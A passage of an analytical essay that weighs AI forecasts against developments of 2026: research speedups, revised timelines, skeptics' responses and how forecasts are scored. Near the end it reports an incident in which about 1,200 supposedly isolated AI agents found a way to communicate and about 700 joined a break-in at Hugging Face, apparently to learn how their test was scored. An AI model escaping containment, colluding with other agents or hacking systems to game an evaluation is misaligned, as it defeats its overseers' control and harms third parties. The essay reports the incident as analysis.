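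METR's report was their biggest single reason. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, a level that the scenario in *AI 2027* reaches five months later. Even the most aggressive version of their own model gave less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speedup by November.

A surprise that big can mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. Suppose METR would report such a speedup 80 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. Someone who fully trusted the 4 percent figure should then think the speedup is only about 25 percent likely to be real. Lifland and colleagues concluded instead that their model was wrong, though they couldn't yet say where. They may be right, since simpler methods that extend recent trends also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But they wrote quickly because they thought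 the matter urgent, and they warned that their modeling might contain errors.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports several revisions, including one by the forecasting group Sentinel, which brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. These changes are not all independent evidence. Cotra works at METR, though she had no part in the study, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on a draft of her essay about it. One report about one company prompted much of the movement in November.

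The LEAP panel's forecasts changed much less, partly because the panel answered before the summer of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Panelists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity.

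| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters, the group that had underestimated AI the most, changed their minds the most. In 2025 they most often rated AI a technology of the decade, and by 2026 a technology of the century. Among all participants, however, 74 percent stayed within one point of their earlier answer, and 11 percent lowered it by more than a point.

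The panel's dates for AGI are still far from the AI Futures Project's. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and superforecasters expected it in 2047. Because these dates assume it happens this century, the year by which experts would give AGI an even chance without that assumption is later, probably in the late 2050s. The definition was demanding, because the system had to beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. Even so, the gap of more than twenty years between two groups that study the same evidence is no smaller than the gaps in the older surveys.

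### What skeptics have said since September 2026

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is the clearest case of someone who says events have overtaken his earlier skepticism. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and many colleagues dismissed the idea of an AI takeover by listing the warning signs that would have to come first: AI agents would break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and AI would solve famous mathematical problems. He now thinks those signs have appeared. He complains about people who respond to each one by saying nobody ever doubted it would happen, then naming a new feat that would really impress them.

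A few skeptics were unlucky in their timing. In late August, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi argued in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians had little to fear in the short term. They granted that AI was producing stunning results but called it "nowhere near as capable" as experienced academic mathematicians. The Navier–Stokes result came within weeks. The two could still defend a version of their claim, since solving a famous problem does not take every skill a mathematician has, but readers of their article would hardly have expected that autumn's results.

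Gary Marcus has changed his tone more than his position. Two days after the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis, he called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), but gave reasons to expect little from it elsewhere. Levent Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, had guided Claude for months. They also relied on Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing for it. Medicine and business, Marcus argued, have nothing comparable. He likened the result to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

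Marcus points out that he predicted in 2024 that methods of this kind would help more in mathematics than in other fields. METR's finding that AI still does badly at work requiring judgment supports him. But he badly underestimated how far AI would get in mathematics. Todd reports that in July 2025, when Schmidt predicted AI's progress in the field, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy."

Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from the same fact. In the comment Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods to work on anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He and Marcus seem to agree that AI advances fastest where answers are easy to check, so they disagree mainly about whether AI research is such a field. METR's report suggests that much of AI research is easy to check, but leaves open whether that includes choosing what to study.

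De Toffoli and Duede respond by changing the definition of a proof to something people can share, understand and learn from, which they think rules out the AI results. The length of the Riemann proof gives their view some support. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that it runs to 17 million lines of code, probably more than people have ever written in Lean. Several independent proof-checkers confirmed every step. De Toffoli and Duede's definition doesn't affect whether forecasters correctly judged what AI could do, though they may be right about what mathematicians should value.

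Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have revised their thesis since the autumn's results, which is consistent with their rule about breakthroughs in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. But they also conceded that self-improving AI would count against their thesis. The speedup at Anthropic is the closest thing to that so far, so by their own standard they should be somewhat less confident. They planned to finish a book on their view in late 2026 and may respond there.

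The two sides' willingness to change their minds is hard to compare. The AI Futures Project publishes the dates it forecasts, so anyone can see when it revises them. Few skeptics have ever given a numerical forecast, so one who quietly went from 2 percent to 20 percent would leave no record of the change.

### Did selection make the forecasts too early?

Company leaders and the *AI 2027* group forecast AI's abilities slightly too early, as expected from selection effects, but less committed groups made larger errors by expecting too little. At 75 percent of the predicted pace, something that *AI 2027* expected in a year takes 16 months. AI Impacts had estimated that asking unusually optimistic groups could bring forecasts of human-level AI forward by about two decades. A bias of that size did not dominate these short-range forecasts, because the enthusiasts would then have been the furthest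 from the truth.

This supports the rival explanation that people close to the work knew something others didn't. It does not rule out selection, since optimism and knowledge can both lead people to predict faster progress, and in these years optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate. All the forecasts in the first table depended on the same burst of progress, so they are closer to one test than to seven independent ones, and the same people would have looked gullible if AI had stalled in 2026.

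Selection also affects which believers people remember. Dan Williams mentions that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of AI's development up to 2026 held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo is well known partly for that reason. If a hundred people had written such scenarios and each had a 5 percent chance of getting it about right by luck, about five of them would now seem to have great foresight. *AI 2027* is a better test of his judgment, because people were already watching him when he and his colleagues published it. Its timeline was somewhat too fast, but it came closer than most forecasts of the time.

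Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AGI or a transformed economy will arrive, which are the forecasts where AI Impacts expected the bias. The forecasters who were nearly right about benchmarks may still be decades too early about these dates.

### How the choice of forecasts changes the score

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reaches a very different conclusion from Todd's. The website tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By mid-August it had settled five of its twelve predictions, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four failed predictions were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90 percent of code, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

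Predictions that attract attention are likely to be extreme, so a collection of them will make believers look bad. The Ledger also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a slightly optimistic forecast. Both methods are defensible. An investor with a deadline needs the Ledger's, but Todd's is more informative about where AI is heading.

Todd's choice of questions favors believers in transformative AI. Many are about benchmark scores and revenue, which rose quickly, and few are about whether AI has changed how a hospital or a court works. Benchmarks test tasks that a computer can grade, which are also the tasks that companies can most easily train AI to do. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably have scored much better if all the questions had been about AI's diffusion into institutions such as hospitals and courts.

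Skeptics' predictions are missing from both lists. All five settled forecasts in the Ledger said that AI would do something by a certain date. People tend not to collect claims that AI will *not* do something, as once happened with Mitch Kapor's side of his bet. This omission hides some of the skeptics' mistakes about mathematics, but it also hides each year in which they were right that driverless trucks and mass unemployment would not arrive.

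### Catastrophe and the speed of social change

Someone can be right about what AI will be able to do and still be wrong about how it will affect the world. Most of the skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration already expected AI to surpass people at most valuable mental work this century, so the results of 2026 mostly confirm their view. They should worry somewhat more if this happens in the 2020s instead of the 2090s, because people will have less time to prepare. But their main reason for doubt was that humanity is hard to wipe out, and a mathematical proof has no bearing on that.

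The year's most alarming incident is just as ambiguous. In August, METR published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. This looks very much like the warning signs on Aaronson's old list. But the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, which is very different from seeking power over people. The median participant on each side of the collaboration had said that published examples of AI seeking power would not change their estimate.

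The speedup at Anthropic is only months old, so forecasts about social change can't be judged yet. Narayanan and Kapoor will have passed a severe test if AI research keeps accelerating for several years while employment and growth stay ordinary, and failed it if the economy changes within a year or two of the change in research.
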